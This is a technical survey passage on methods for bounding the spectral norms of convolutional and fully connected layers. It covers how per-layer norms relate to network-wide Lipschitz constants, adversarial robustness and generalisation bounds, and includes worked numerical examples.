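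Division turns $A$ into $A/3$, with singular values 1 and 1/3, so vectors in the direction that $A$ left unchanged now shrink to a third of their length. Gouk and colleagues describe the result as the closest matrix to $A$ that meets the constraint, measuring distance by the norm of the difference. In the spectral norm, $A/3$ is as close as possible, at distance 2, but the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, is equally close. In the Frobenius norm, the identity is closer, at distance 2 compared with 2.11 for $A/3$.

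The bound of 1 is only as reliable as the estimate of the norm. For example, dividing the filter (1, 1, 1) by the norm of its reshaped kernel, $\sqrt{3}$, leaves a convolution with norm 1.73 rather than 1. Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself, but this also underestimates the norm, so the layer usually ends up slightly above its limit.

### Clipping

Clipping $A$ at 1 gives the identity matrix. In general, if $M = UDV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of a layer, clipping at $c$ replaces each entry $D_{ii}$ with $\min(D_{ii}, c)$ and multiplies the three factors back together. The result is the closest matrix to $M$, in the Frobenius norm, whose spectral norm is at most $c$.

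Sedghi and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the kernel, which gives one small matrix per frequency, then clip the singular values of each matrix and transform back. The result is still a convolution, but its kernel can be as large as the image. To get back to a $k$-by-$k$ kernel, they set all the other weights to zero.

The filter (1, 1, 1) applied to four numbers is an example of this last step. Its values at the four frequencies are 3, 1, −1 and 1, so a threshold of 1 changes only the first, from 3 to 1. This subtracts 2/4 from the weight at each of the four positions, including the fourth, which was 0. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose singular values are all 1. Cutting it back to three taps leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose largest singular value is 1.5.

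A second round of clipping and cutting gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375), with norm 1.125, and a third gives a norm of 1.031. The excess over the threshold falls to a quarter each time, so the norm approaches 1 without reaching it. In general, clipping moves the kernel to the nearest layer with bounded norm, and cutting moves it to the nearest layer with a small kernel. Both sets of layers are convex, so alternating between them leads to a layer that is in both.

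In this example the limit is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which matches the result of dividing by 3 because the three weights are equal. For the filter (1, 2, 1), whose singular values are 4, 2, 0 and 2, alternating clipping at 3 leads to (0.67, 1.67, 0.67) and division leads to (0.75, 1.5, 0.75). Clipping changes the singular values below the threshold from 2, 0 and 2 to 1.67, 0.33 and 1.67, while division changes them to 1.5, 0 and 1.5. So clipping a small kernel does change the singular values below the threshold, though here it disturbs them less than division does.

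Sedghi and colleagues clip and cut once every 100 training steps rather than alternating until convergence. Each round starts from the result of the last one, and they found that a single round often brought the norm close to the target. The norm is therefore only approximately bounded at any moment.

The time clipping takes depends heavily on the width of the network. With a residual network of 2.4 million weights, Sedghi and colleagues clipped after every step, and 10,000 steps took about three hours. Clipping the reshaped kernel instead took about four hours, possibly because the exact method splits into many small problems that a graphics processor can solve in parallel.

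In a wider network with 17 million weights, clipping all the layers once took Senderovich and colleagues 6.2 minutes, while division took 0.6 seconds. At those speeds, clipping every 100 steps would add about 80 hours to their 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, and dividing after every step would add about 13 hours.

### Clipping without leaving the small kernel

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, avoid the oversized kernel by changing only the layer's existing weights. Their method, FastClip, tracks the most stretched direction $v_1$ during training with PowerQR, the routine in the table above. PowerQR uses the software that computes gradients for training. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$ with respect to $x$ is $M^\top M x$, which is one round of power iteration. This works for any padding and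 stride, and also for a convolution and the batch normalisation after it, taken together as one linear map.

Every 100 steps, FastClip takes gradient steps on

$$\tfrac12\left\|f_{W'}(v_1) - f_W\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\sigma_1}v_1\right)\right\|^2$$

with respect to the new weights $W'$, which start out equal to the old weights $W$. The second term is the output that the layer would produce for $v_1$ if its largest singular value were $c$. For a fully connected layer, the gradient is $(\sigma_1 - c)\,u_1v_1^\top$. A step of size 1 lowers $\sigma_1$ to exactly $c$ and leaves the other singular values alone.

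In a convolution, each weight acts at every position, so the same step goes too far. For the filter (1, 1, 1) with threshold 1, $v_1$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and every output is too large by 1. The gradient is 2 for each weight. A step of size 1 gives (−1, −1, −1), which has norm 3 again, while a step of size 1/3 gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has norm 1. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report that they needed a step size below 1 for convolutions, so they allow several smaller steps.

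Each FastClip correction during training deals with only one direction. FastClip then starts from a new random vector to find the direction that is now stretched most. If many singular values exceed the threshold, bringing the norm down takes many corrections. In tests by the researchers who proposed it, FastClip was the only one of five methods that brought the norm to 1 for all four tested combinations of kernel size, padding and stride.

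Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also object in principle to clipping the whole spectrum at once, because of the equal pairs that limit the spectrum of a wrap-around convolution. For a single filter $f$ of width $k$ on a signal of length $n$, they derive

$$\sigma_u^2 = c_0 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} c_i \cos\frac{2\pi u i}{n}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j f_j f_{j+i}.$$

For (1, 1, 1), the coefficients are 3, 2 and 1, and the formula gives the squared singular values 9, 1, 1 and 1. The cosine is the same for $u$ and $n-u$, which explains the pairs. They prove this for layers with one input channel or one output channel. The pairing also holds with more channels on both sides, because the small matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates. Sedghi and colleagues had already noted that only about half of a layer's singular values are distinct.

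The difficulty with clipping comes from the size of the kernel, not from the pairing of singular values. Clipping changes equal singular values equally, so the pairs survive, and a kernel as large as the image can always represent the result. In the example above, the clipped filter (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) needs four weights but the kernel has only three, and cutting off the fourth raised the norm from 1 to 1.5. FastClip has the same restriction on kernel size. It reaches norm 1 in this example, but the three other singular values drop from 1 to 1/3.

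### Clipping a smaller core

Senderovich and colleagues kept exact clipping and made the layer cheaper to clip. They restrict the kernel to a form known as a tensor-train decomposition:

$$K_{pqdc} = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{r}\sum_{\beta=1}^{r} Q_{d\alpha}\, G_{pq\alpha\beta}\, R_{\beta c} .$$

Here $p$ and $q$ give the position in the kernel, $d$ is the input channel and $c$ is the output channel. $Q$, $G$ (the core) and $R$ are the weights of the three convolutions described earlier, with $r$ channels in the middle.

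To see why the core keeps the layer's nonzero singular values when $Q$ has orthonormal columns and $R$ has orthonormal rows, let $T_Q$, $T_G$ and $T_R$ be the matrices of the three convolutions, and let $T_G = U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the core. The whole layer is

$$T_R\,T_G\,T_Q = (T_R U)\,\Sigma\,(T_Q^\top V)^\top .$$

At every pixel, $T_R$ and $T_Q^\top$ map $r$ numbers into a larger space while preserving lengths and angles, so the columns of $T_R U$ and $T_Q^\top V$ are still perpendicular and of length one. The right-hand side is therefore a singular value decomposition of the whole layer, with the same $\Sigma$ as the core.

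Suppose a layer adds two input channels with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and applies the filter (1, 1, 1) to the sum. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the condition holds. At frequency 0, the layer's small matrix is the row (1.8, 2.4), whose norm is 3, the same as the magnitude of the filter's own response at that frequency.

Requiring $Q$ and $R$ to be orthonormal doesn't further restrict which layers can be represented. Any other matrices in their place split into an orthonormal factor and a triangular one (the QR decomposition), and the core can absorb the triangular factor. The smaller number of channels does restrict the layers. A layer of this form has at most $rn^2$ nonzero singular values, so if $r$ is smaller than $m$, some changes to the input have no effect on the output.

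Halving the number of channels makes the decomposition up to eight times faster in theory and cuts its memory use to a quarter. In the network with 17 million weights, clipping became 3.3 times faster with $r = 256$ and 4.1 times faster with $r = 192$. At $r = 256$, the 80 hours of clipping would fall to about 24, which is still longer than division takes without compression.

### All singular values at one, by penalty

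Parseval networks, the 2017 method of Cisse and colleagues, push every singular value of a weight matrix towards one. In the notation of Brau and colleagues, the penalty is

$$R_\beta(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\left\|W^\top W - I\right\|_F^2 ,$$

which is zero only if the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and of length one. A gradient step on this penalty alone, with step size and $\beta$ both set to 1/2, replaces $W$ by $W\left(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\right)$. This changes each singular value $s$ separately, to $s(3 - s^2)/2$.

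For $A/3$, the singular value 1 stays the same, and the other rises from 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999. For $A$ itself the iteration fails, because a singular value of 3 becomes −9 and then grows without limit. The matrix must therefore start with norm at most 1. Brau and colleagues point out that, with these settings, the penalty step is identical to one step of a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal.

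During training, the gradient of the ordinary loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few such steps after each update. The layers therefore end up close to orthogonal, but without a strict bound. For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues applied the condition to the reshaped kernel and scaled down the layer's output to allow for the overlapping windows. But orthonormal rows in the reshaped kernel don't make the singular values of the convolution equal to one.

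Miyato and colleagues also object that such penalties erase the differences between singular values by forcing them all to one, whereas dividing them all by the largest one keeps their proportions. Whether this is a drawback depends on the purpose, because a layer whose singular values are all one also never shrinks the difference between two inputs.

### All singular values at one, by construction

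A layer can also be made orthogonal by using a fixed formula to compute its weights from free parameters $\theta$, whatever values $\theta$ takes. The optimiser then adjusts $\theta$ instead of the weights. The table lists five such formulas from the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, where $S = \theta - \theta^\top$ and $D$ is the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of $\theta^\top\theta$.

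| Construction | Formula for a matrix | Use in a convolution | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block convolutions (BCOP) | The iteration above, run on $\theta$ | Chain of $2k-1$ small orthogonal kernels | All one |
| Cayley transform | $(I - S)(I + S)^{-1}$ | At each frequency | All one |
| Skew-symmetric exponential (SOC) | $I + S + S^2/2 + S^3/6 + \cdots$ | Convolutions replace the products | All one, up to the error from stopping the series |
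| Block reflection (BRO) | $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | At each frequency | All one |
| Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | Row sums also run over kernel positions | At most one |

A signal of four numbers can illustrate the Cayley transform, starting with the free filter (1, 0, 0). Transposing this filter reverses it to (0, 0, 1), and subtracting the transpose from the original gives $S$ = (1, 0, −1). At the four frequencies, $S$ has the values 0, −2i, 0 and 2i. These are all zero or purely imaginary because the weight at each shift is the negative of the weight at the opposite shift. The transform turns each value $s$ into $(1-s)/(1+s)$, which gives 1, −0.6 + 0.8i, 1 and −0.6 − 0.8i.

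Each of these numbers has absolute value 1, so all the singular values are 1. This happens for every imaginary $s$, since $1-s$ and $1+s$ are complex conjugates and have the same absolute value. Transforming back gives the filter (−0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8). The squares of its entries add up to 1, and it is perpendicular to each of its shifted copies, as the rows of an orthogonal matrix must be.

The free filter had one nonzero weight, but the resulting kernel has nonzero weights in all four positions. On real images the kernel would be as large as the image, so layers of this kind multiply in the frequency domain instead of sliding a kernel. With several channels, they also have to invert an $m$-by-$m$ matrix at every frequency, at each training step. At test time the software can store the inverted matrices, but it still needs two Fourier transforms per layer.

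The exponential avoids the Fourier transform by applying the filter $S$ repeatedly and adding up the results. Software has to cut this series short, so the layer is close to orthogonal only if the omitted terms are negligible. At the frequency where $S$ equals −2i, stopping after the second, third, fourth and fifth powers gives absolute values of 2.24, 1.20, 0.75 and 0.99 instead of 1. The layer also recomputes the series for every input, in both training and testing.

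Block convolutions give an ordinary $k$-by-$k$ kernel that software can store. One way to build a factor that widens the kernel is to leave some combinations of channels in place and shift the others by one pixel. With wrap-around, the shift only moves values around, so each factor preserves the length of its input, and so does a chain of them. With zero padding, values shifted past the edge are lost, so some singular values fall below one, though the norm still cannot exceed one.

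Almost-orthogonal rescaling also keeps the small kernel, and it needs no iteration or inversion. For $A$, the rows of $A^\top A$ are (5, 4) and (4, 5), which both sum to 9, so the method divides $A$ by $\sqrt{9} = 3$. This is the same as dividing by the largest singular value. If the columns of $\theta$ are already perpendicular, the method only corrects their lengths, and the result is orthogonal. In other cases, it guarantees a norm of at most one, but the other singular values have to be raised by training.

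Brau and colleagues also describe optimisers that keep a matrix orthogonal without any formula inside the network. These optimisers remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then move along the curved set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line. Brau and colleagues know of no such method for $k$-by-$k$ kernels. LipNeXt, a recent network design, avoids this problem by replacing the kernel with fixed shifts of the image between multiplications by orthogonal matrices, which the optimiser can train.

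### Bounding the update instead of the weights

Some optimisers control singular values to limit how far a single step can change a layer's output. Muon, which appeared in 2024, takes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix and brings its singular values close to one, using a polynomial iteration similar to the one for Parseval networks. It then multiplies the result by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts it from the weights. This places no limit on the weights themselves, so after $T$ steps their spectral norm can have grown by about $\eta T$, or 20 for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.02.

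Combining such an optimiser with weight decay does bound the weights. If each step first multiplies the matrix by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and then subtracts an update of norm at most $\eta$, the norm cannot exceed its starting value or $1/\lambda$, whichever is larger. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is 10 per layer, far above the other methods' targets, which are near 1. For convolutions, Muon works on the reshaped kernel, so the norm of the convolution itself can be up to $k$ times the norm of that matrix.

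## How closely do layer norms track the sensitivity of the whole network?

All these methods act on one layer at a time, whereas errors and attacks depend on the whole network. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, spell out the reasoning that connects the two. According to this reasoning, large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which means a large local constant around real images. The scores then change sharply near those images, so a small perturbation can change the prediction.

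The argument would hold as far as the local constants if it were about small norms. By the product rule, small layer norms imply a small global constant, provided that the rule covers every component of the network, and no local constant can exceed the global one. But every step can fail when the norms are large. A network with large layer norms may be insensitive, and a network with a large global constant may still be robust at every image it receives.

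### Large norms that cancel

Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it can be loose. For example, if one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has norm 2, so the bound is 4. Together they return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Both values stay the same if a ReLU is placed between the layers.

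The ReLU can also remove a signal completely. If $M$ is a positive number, $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx)$ is never negative. Multiplying it by $-M$ gives a number that is never positive, which a second ReLU turns into zero. So $\mathrm{ReLU}(-M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx))$ is zero for every $x$, although with $M = 1{,}000$ the product rule allows a stretch of up to a million. The same happens if $M$ is a matrix without negative entries. Liang and Huang use diagonal matrices to prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and a Lipschitz constant of 0. Such a network is useless because it ignores its input, but partial cancellation is common in networks used in practice.

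Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out when the product rule is exact. The direction in which one layer produces its largest output has to be the direction that the next layer stretches most, and this has to hold at every step through the network. The ReLU between two layers can help only by switching some coordinates off. If $u$ is the output direction of one layer and $v$ is the most stretched input direction of the next, both of length one, the best possible match is

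$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^n} \Big|\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,u_i v_i\Big| .$$

For two random directions in high dimensions, about half the products $u_i v_i$ are positive and half are negative, so without the ReLU they nearly cancel. The best choice of $s$ keeps only the products of one sign, and Scaman and Virmaux prove that the sum then tends to $1/\pi$, about 0.32. If each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, the product rule therefore overstates the constant by a factor of about $\pi$ for every ReLU layer. For a network with five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, the factor is $\pi^4$, or about 97.

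The refinement helps most when each layer's largest singular value is far above its second. Let $r$ be the second singular value divided by the first, and suppose that it is the same in all layers. For random directions, the theorem of Scaman and Virmaux multiplies the bound at each ReLU layer by about 0.32 when $r$ is 0 and by 0.54 when $r$ is 0.1, and it gives no reduction once $r$ exceeds about 0.41. In a convolution with wrap-around padding, the largest singular value often belongs to one of the equal pairs described earlier, so $r$ is 1. The theorem then gives no reduction, although the network's true Lipschitz constant may still be far below the product of the layer norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still presents this 2018 analysis as the way to account for alignment between layers.

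In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the kernels (2, 1) and (2, −1) both have norm 3, but they stretch different directions most, so the product rule gives 9 while the true constant is 3. Clipping their singular values at 1 turns both into the identity, which lowers the product from 9 to 1 but the true constant only from 3 to 1. Dividing both kernels by 3 instead lowers both numbers ninefold, to 1 and 1/3. In this example, clipping tightens the bound as well as making the network less sensitive, so the drop in the product exaggerates the drop in sensitivity.

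The product rule also ignores which activation stands between the layers, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Its bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including the absolute value, whose slope is −1 or 1, and the ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1. Suppose one layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$ and the next adds the two numbers. Both layers have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. With the absolute value in between, the output is $2|x|$ and the bound is exact. With a ReLU, one of the two numbers is always zero, so the output is $|x|$ and the true constant is 1.

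### How large the gap is in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux also prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with only two layers. Each ReLU can be on or off, so adding one doubles the number of combinations. For larger networks, researchers therefore compare an upper bound with a lower bound, which is the largest sensitivity they can find by searching.

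The table gives Scaman and Virmaux's results for two series of small networks. The fully connected networks take only two numbers as input, so a grid search comes close to their true constant. The convolutional networks classify small grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the search probably missed the points where these networks are steepest. The refined bound accounts for the alignment of neighbouring layers.

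| Network | Layers | Product of norms | Refined bound | Largest sensitivity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| Fully connected | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
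| Convolutional | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

In the fully connected networks, the product of the layer norms is about five times the measured Lipschitz constant with four layers and more than a thousand times with ten. From four layers to seven, the product grows ninefold while the measured constant hardly changes. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product of 36 million and a refined bound of 5.5 million, but did not establish whether either is close to the true constant. Others have found similar gaps in small networks. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which the product is 727 and the largest observed sensitivity is 19.3.

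Part of this looseness comes from taking the norm of each matrix before multiplying. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) develops bounds that multiply weight matrices before taking a norm, which lets positive and negative terms cancel. These bounds can be much smaller than the product of norms, but they depend on the layers jointly, so controlling each layer's singular values does not directly control them.

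For a modern network, the product of the layer norms is a very loose upper bound on sensitivity. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, on ImageNet and measured its local sensitivity at 200,000 images. The bound exceeded the largest value they found by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, it was already around $10^{27}$.

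The searches could have missed inputs where the network is more sensitive, so Khromov and Singh looked for such inputs in a ResNet-18. They took the 1,000 images at which that network was most sensitive, blended them to make a million new inputs, and measured the sensitivity at each one. The values shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. The network could still be much more sensitive at some other input, but this result makes it unlikely that the product of the layer norms describes its behaviour on anything resembling a photograph.

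A bound that is far too high could still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the true sensitivity. The evidence that it does is mixed. In a small fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, Khromov and Singh found that training multiplied the product of the layer norms by 66 and the largest observed sensitivity by 63. With 65,536 units per layer, training multiplied the product by 10 and the observed sensitivity by 40. Across convolutional networks of increasing width, both measures rose until the network was just wide enough to fit its training data, then fell. So the product can follow a broad trend across networks of one design, but how much it changes is a poor estimate of how much sensitivity changes.

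### Batch normalisation undoes a change of scale

None of the calculations above used the fact that most convolutional classifiers put a batch normalisation after each convolution. Suppose that someone halves all the weights of a kernel. Each output channel then has half its former mean and half its former standard deviation. Batch normalisation divides by that standard deviation, which doubles the channel back to where it was. If $z$ is the convolution's output in one channel, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then for any $c > 0$

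$$\gamma\,\frac{cz - c\mu}{cs} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned factor and shift. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the actual formula makes this slightly inexact, but it matters only for channels that hardly vary.

Division therefore doesn't change the function that the convolution and the normalisation compute together, but clipping does, because it changes the ratios between the singular values. Dividing the filter (1, 2, 1) from the previous examples to norm 3 gives (0.75, 1.5, 0.75), which the normalisation makes equivalent to the original. Clipping it at 3 gives (0.67, 1.67, 0.67), which is equivalent to (1, 2.5, 1) and gives more weight to the middle pixel. The normalisation still resets the overall size of the spectrum, so clipping permanently changes only its shape.

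In Miyato and colleagues' version, the network computes with $W/\sigma_1(W)$. If batch normalisation follows, it cancels the factor $1/\sigma_1(W)$. The loss and its gradients with respect to $W$ are then the same with or without the division, so the division doesn't affect training, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. It can still affect layers without a normalisation after them, usually the last one. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured a test accuracy of 94.82% with this kind of division and 94.77% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

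Gouk and colleagues instead overwrite the stored weights, and this does have an effect, on the speed of learning. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't depend on the scale of $W$, then differentiating $\mathcal{L}(cW) = \mathcal{L}(W)$ gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(W).$$

Halving a kernel's weights doubles its gradient, so a step of ordinary gradient descent is twice as long and, relative to the weights, four times as large. The effective learning rate is proportional to $\eta/\|W\|^2$, where $\eta$ is the nominal rate, so dividing a kernel by 3 has the same effect as multiplying $\eta$ by 9. Two networks trained with the same nominal rate, one with norm control and one without, can therefore differ because of their effective learning rates rather than their Lipschitz constants. Weight decay also shrinks the kernels, so it has the same side effect.

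After training, the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation is the largest of its fixed multipliers $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+\epsilon}$ over all channels. If training makes the kernel's weights half as large, the convolution's norm halves, the variances fall to a quarter and this constant doubles, so the product of the norm and the constant stays the same.

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues observed this compensation under clipping. In a small network trained on MNIST, the norm of the batch normalisation layer rose as they clipped the convolution harder, and the norm of the two layers together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with its convolutions clipped to 1, some pairs of convolution and normalisation layers still had norms far above 1. Liang and Huang reduced norms by weight decay, clipping and a penalty of their own. They also found that the norms of batch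 normalisation layers grew very large in some cases, which they too interpret as compensation.

Gouk and colleagues close this loophole by also limiting the normalisation's multipliers, but this can constrain the network more than necessary. For example, a convolution might multiply two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalisation, which amplifies the weaker channel, might then multiply them by 1 and 10. Together the layers multiply both channels by 1, but the product of their norms is 10. Limiting the normalisation's norm to 1 scales its multipliers down to 0.1 and 1, which shrinks both channels to a tenth of their former size. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues raise this objection and apply FastClip to the convolution and normalisation as a single map, which would leave both layers unchanged in this example.

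Leaving out batch normalisation avoids the problem, but it isn't always possible. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also removed it from a deeper network called Deep Layer Aggregation, which then did not train under the default settings with any of the clipping methods they used.

### Skip connections add to the constant

Sixteen blocks with branches of norm 1 reach the bound of 65,536 only if every branch returns a change in the most sensitive direction unaltered, so that each block doubles it. A branch of norm 1 can also return the change with the opposite sign, which cancels it and leaves the block's output the same. If the branch instead returns a perpendicular change of equal length, the block stretches the change by $\sqrt{2}$, and sixteen such blocks stretch it by 256.

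However, if the branches are weak, with a norm of 0.1, each block scales any difference by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, so sixteen blocks scale it by a factor between 0.19 and 4.6. Small branch norms therefore keep the sensitivity of the whole chain within narrow limits. This depends on the skip connections, because without them weak layers would shrink the signal to almost nothing.

Senderovich and colleagues note that bounding every convolution in a WideResNet, a residual network with many channels, does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This is because the network also contains batch normalisation and a fully connected layer. Skip connections alone would not prevent a bound, since each adds only 1 to the constant of its block. They found that controlling singular values had a larger effect on VGG-19, which has no skip connections, than on the WideResNet. They suspect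 that this is because convolutions in a residual network only correct a signal that the skip connections carry anyway.

A common remedy is to halve the sum, so that a block computes $(x + F(x))/2$. If the branch's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then so is the block's, and so is that of a chain of sixteen such blocks. Following earlier work, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with halved sums in their experiments. Whether halving makes a network usefully less sensitive depends on how it changes the scores, as discussed later.

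### Steep places far from the data

Even if the global constant really is large, the network may be steep only where no images lie. Suppose that an image is a single number, that all images of one class are at −1 or below, and that all images of the other are at 1 or above. A small network can compute the score

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x - 1) - 1,$$

and predict the first class when it is negative and the second when it is positive. The score is −1 up to $x = -0.001$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.001$, and stays there. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Around every image the score is flat, and no perturbation shorter than 1 can change a prediction. Replacing 1,000 by 1 in the formula gives a network with constant 1 and exactly the same predictions for all inputs. The smaller constant makes it easier to prove that the network is robust, but the network is no more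 robust than before.

Liang and Huang prove more generally that a network can have 100% robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that any two images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack. The balls of radius $\epsilon$ around images of different classes then don't touch, so a continuous function can equal the correct label on every ball. A large enough neural network can approximate this function closely enough to classify every image correctly under every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$. They also require the network's outputs to be very different in two neighbouring regions far from all images. If the outputs there differ by at least 1 over a distance of 0.001, the Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000, and the robust accuracy doesn't change.

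The assumption about distances seems to hold in practice. Liang and Huang cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who reported that real image datasets are typically separated in this way, and that the separation in CIFAR-10 is much wider than it needs to be for the usual attack sizes. Yang and colleagues also proved that separated classes allow a classifier with small local constants and perfect robust accuracy. For example, a classifier can score each class by minus the distance to its nearest image. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes each score by at most $\epsilon$, and the margin at every image is more than $2\epsilon$, so no prediction changes. This classifier needs the complete set of possible images with their labels, so the example proves that robust and accurate classifiers exist but doesn't provide a way to train one. Liang and Huang's theorem has the same limitation.

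The example also weakens Liang and Huang's argument against global constraints. They conclude that a small global constant may reduce accuracy because no function with constant 1 can fit $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. That is true if the outputs must have particular values, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, and scoring by distance achieves this with a constant of 1 for each score.

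In trained networks, the steep regions are not as conveniently placed as in these constructions. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on points from three overlapping classes in a square and measured its sensitivity at a million points throughout the square. The maximum was 144 across the square and 136 at the training points, while the product bound was 389. The network was steepest along the boundaries between its classes, which ran close to some of the training points. So in this case the global constant was a good guide to the worst sensitivity near the data. It is a poorer guide to the sensitivity at a typical data point, because one steep point is enough to set the maximum, and Khromov and Singh note that the average can be much lower.

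### Only the ratio of margin to constant matters

The prediction near an image can stay the same even when the local constant is large. If brightening an image raises every score by 100, the local constant is large, but the order of the scores doesn't change. If the scores change by different amounts, another class wins only if it gains more than the margin on the predicted class.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, as in the earlier halving example, scales the Lipschitz constant and every margin by the same factor without changing any prediction on clean or perturbed images. Neither the Lipschitz constant nor the margin alone therefore gives any information about robustness, but their ratio does because the scale factor cancels. For a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ that separates two classes at zero, the ratio $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$ is exactly the distance from $x$ to the nearest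 input with a different prediction.

The halved skip connections are an example of this. In a chain of sixteen blocks without biases or batch normalisation, doubling the input of a ReLU branch doubles its output, so all the halvings can be moved to the end of the chain. The network with halving therefore computes the same scores as the one without, divided by 65,536. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 65,536 to 1, and every margin shrinks by the same factor.

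Scale also explains why layer norms tend to grow during ordinary training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the margins of correctly classified images increase, and enlarging the weights is the easiest way to increase them. Khromov and Singh mention this as a possible cause of the growth they measured, although they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which doesn't keep falling as scores grow. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky observed in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) that the product of norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but that the product divided by the margin fell. Liang and Huang found that adversarially trained networks, which are far more robust than ordinary ones, have layer norms that are just as large or larger. The norms alone don't determine which network has the better ratio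 of margin to norm.

Capping the norms matters because the loss, unlike the predictions, depends on scale. When a network cannot enlarge its scores by enlarging its weights, it can reduce the loss further only by concentrating its limited sensitivity on the directions that separate the classes. This works only if the cap covers the whole network. If the convolutions are capped but the batch normalisation or the last layer is not, training can restore the scale there, and the ratio may not improve.

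## Why should smaller spectral norms improve generalisation?

A network that cannot greatly amplify differences between its inputs has fewer ways to fit its training images by chance. Statistical learning theory turns this idea into upper bounds on the generalisation gap, and since 2017 several of the best-known bounds for neural networks have included the product of the layers' spectral norms. These bounds are proven, but most are far too large to predict the error rate of a network of realistic size, which makes them a weaker reason to lower the norms.

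### What a generalisation bound claims

Suppose someone fixes a network before looking at any data and then tests it on $N$ random images. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding, its true error exceeds the measured error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.7 percentage points.

Training breaks the assumption because it picks the network after seeing the images and may pick one that fits them by chance. If it chooses from $H$ candidates, the inequality holds for all of them at once with $\ln(H/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. A million candidates raise the limit only to 1.4 points. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which raise the limit to about 1,500 points.

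An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 15 is true but uninformative. Such a bound is usually called vacuous, and *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) calls a bound non-vacuous if it is below 1.

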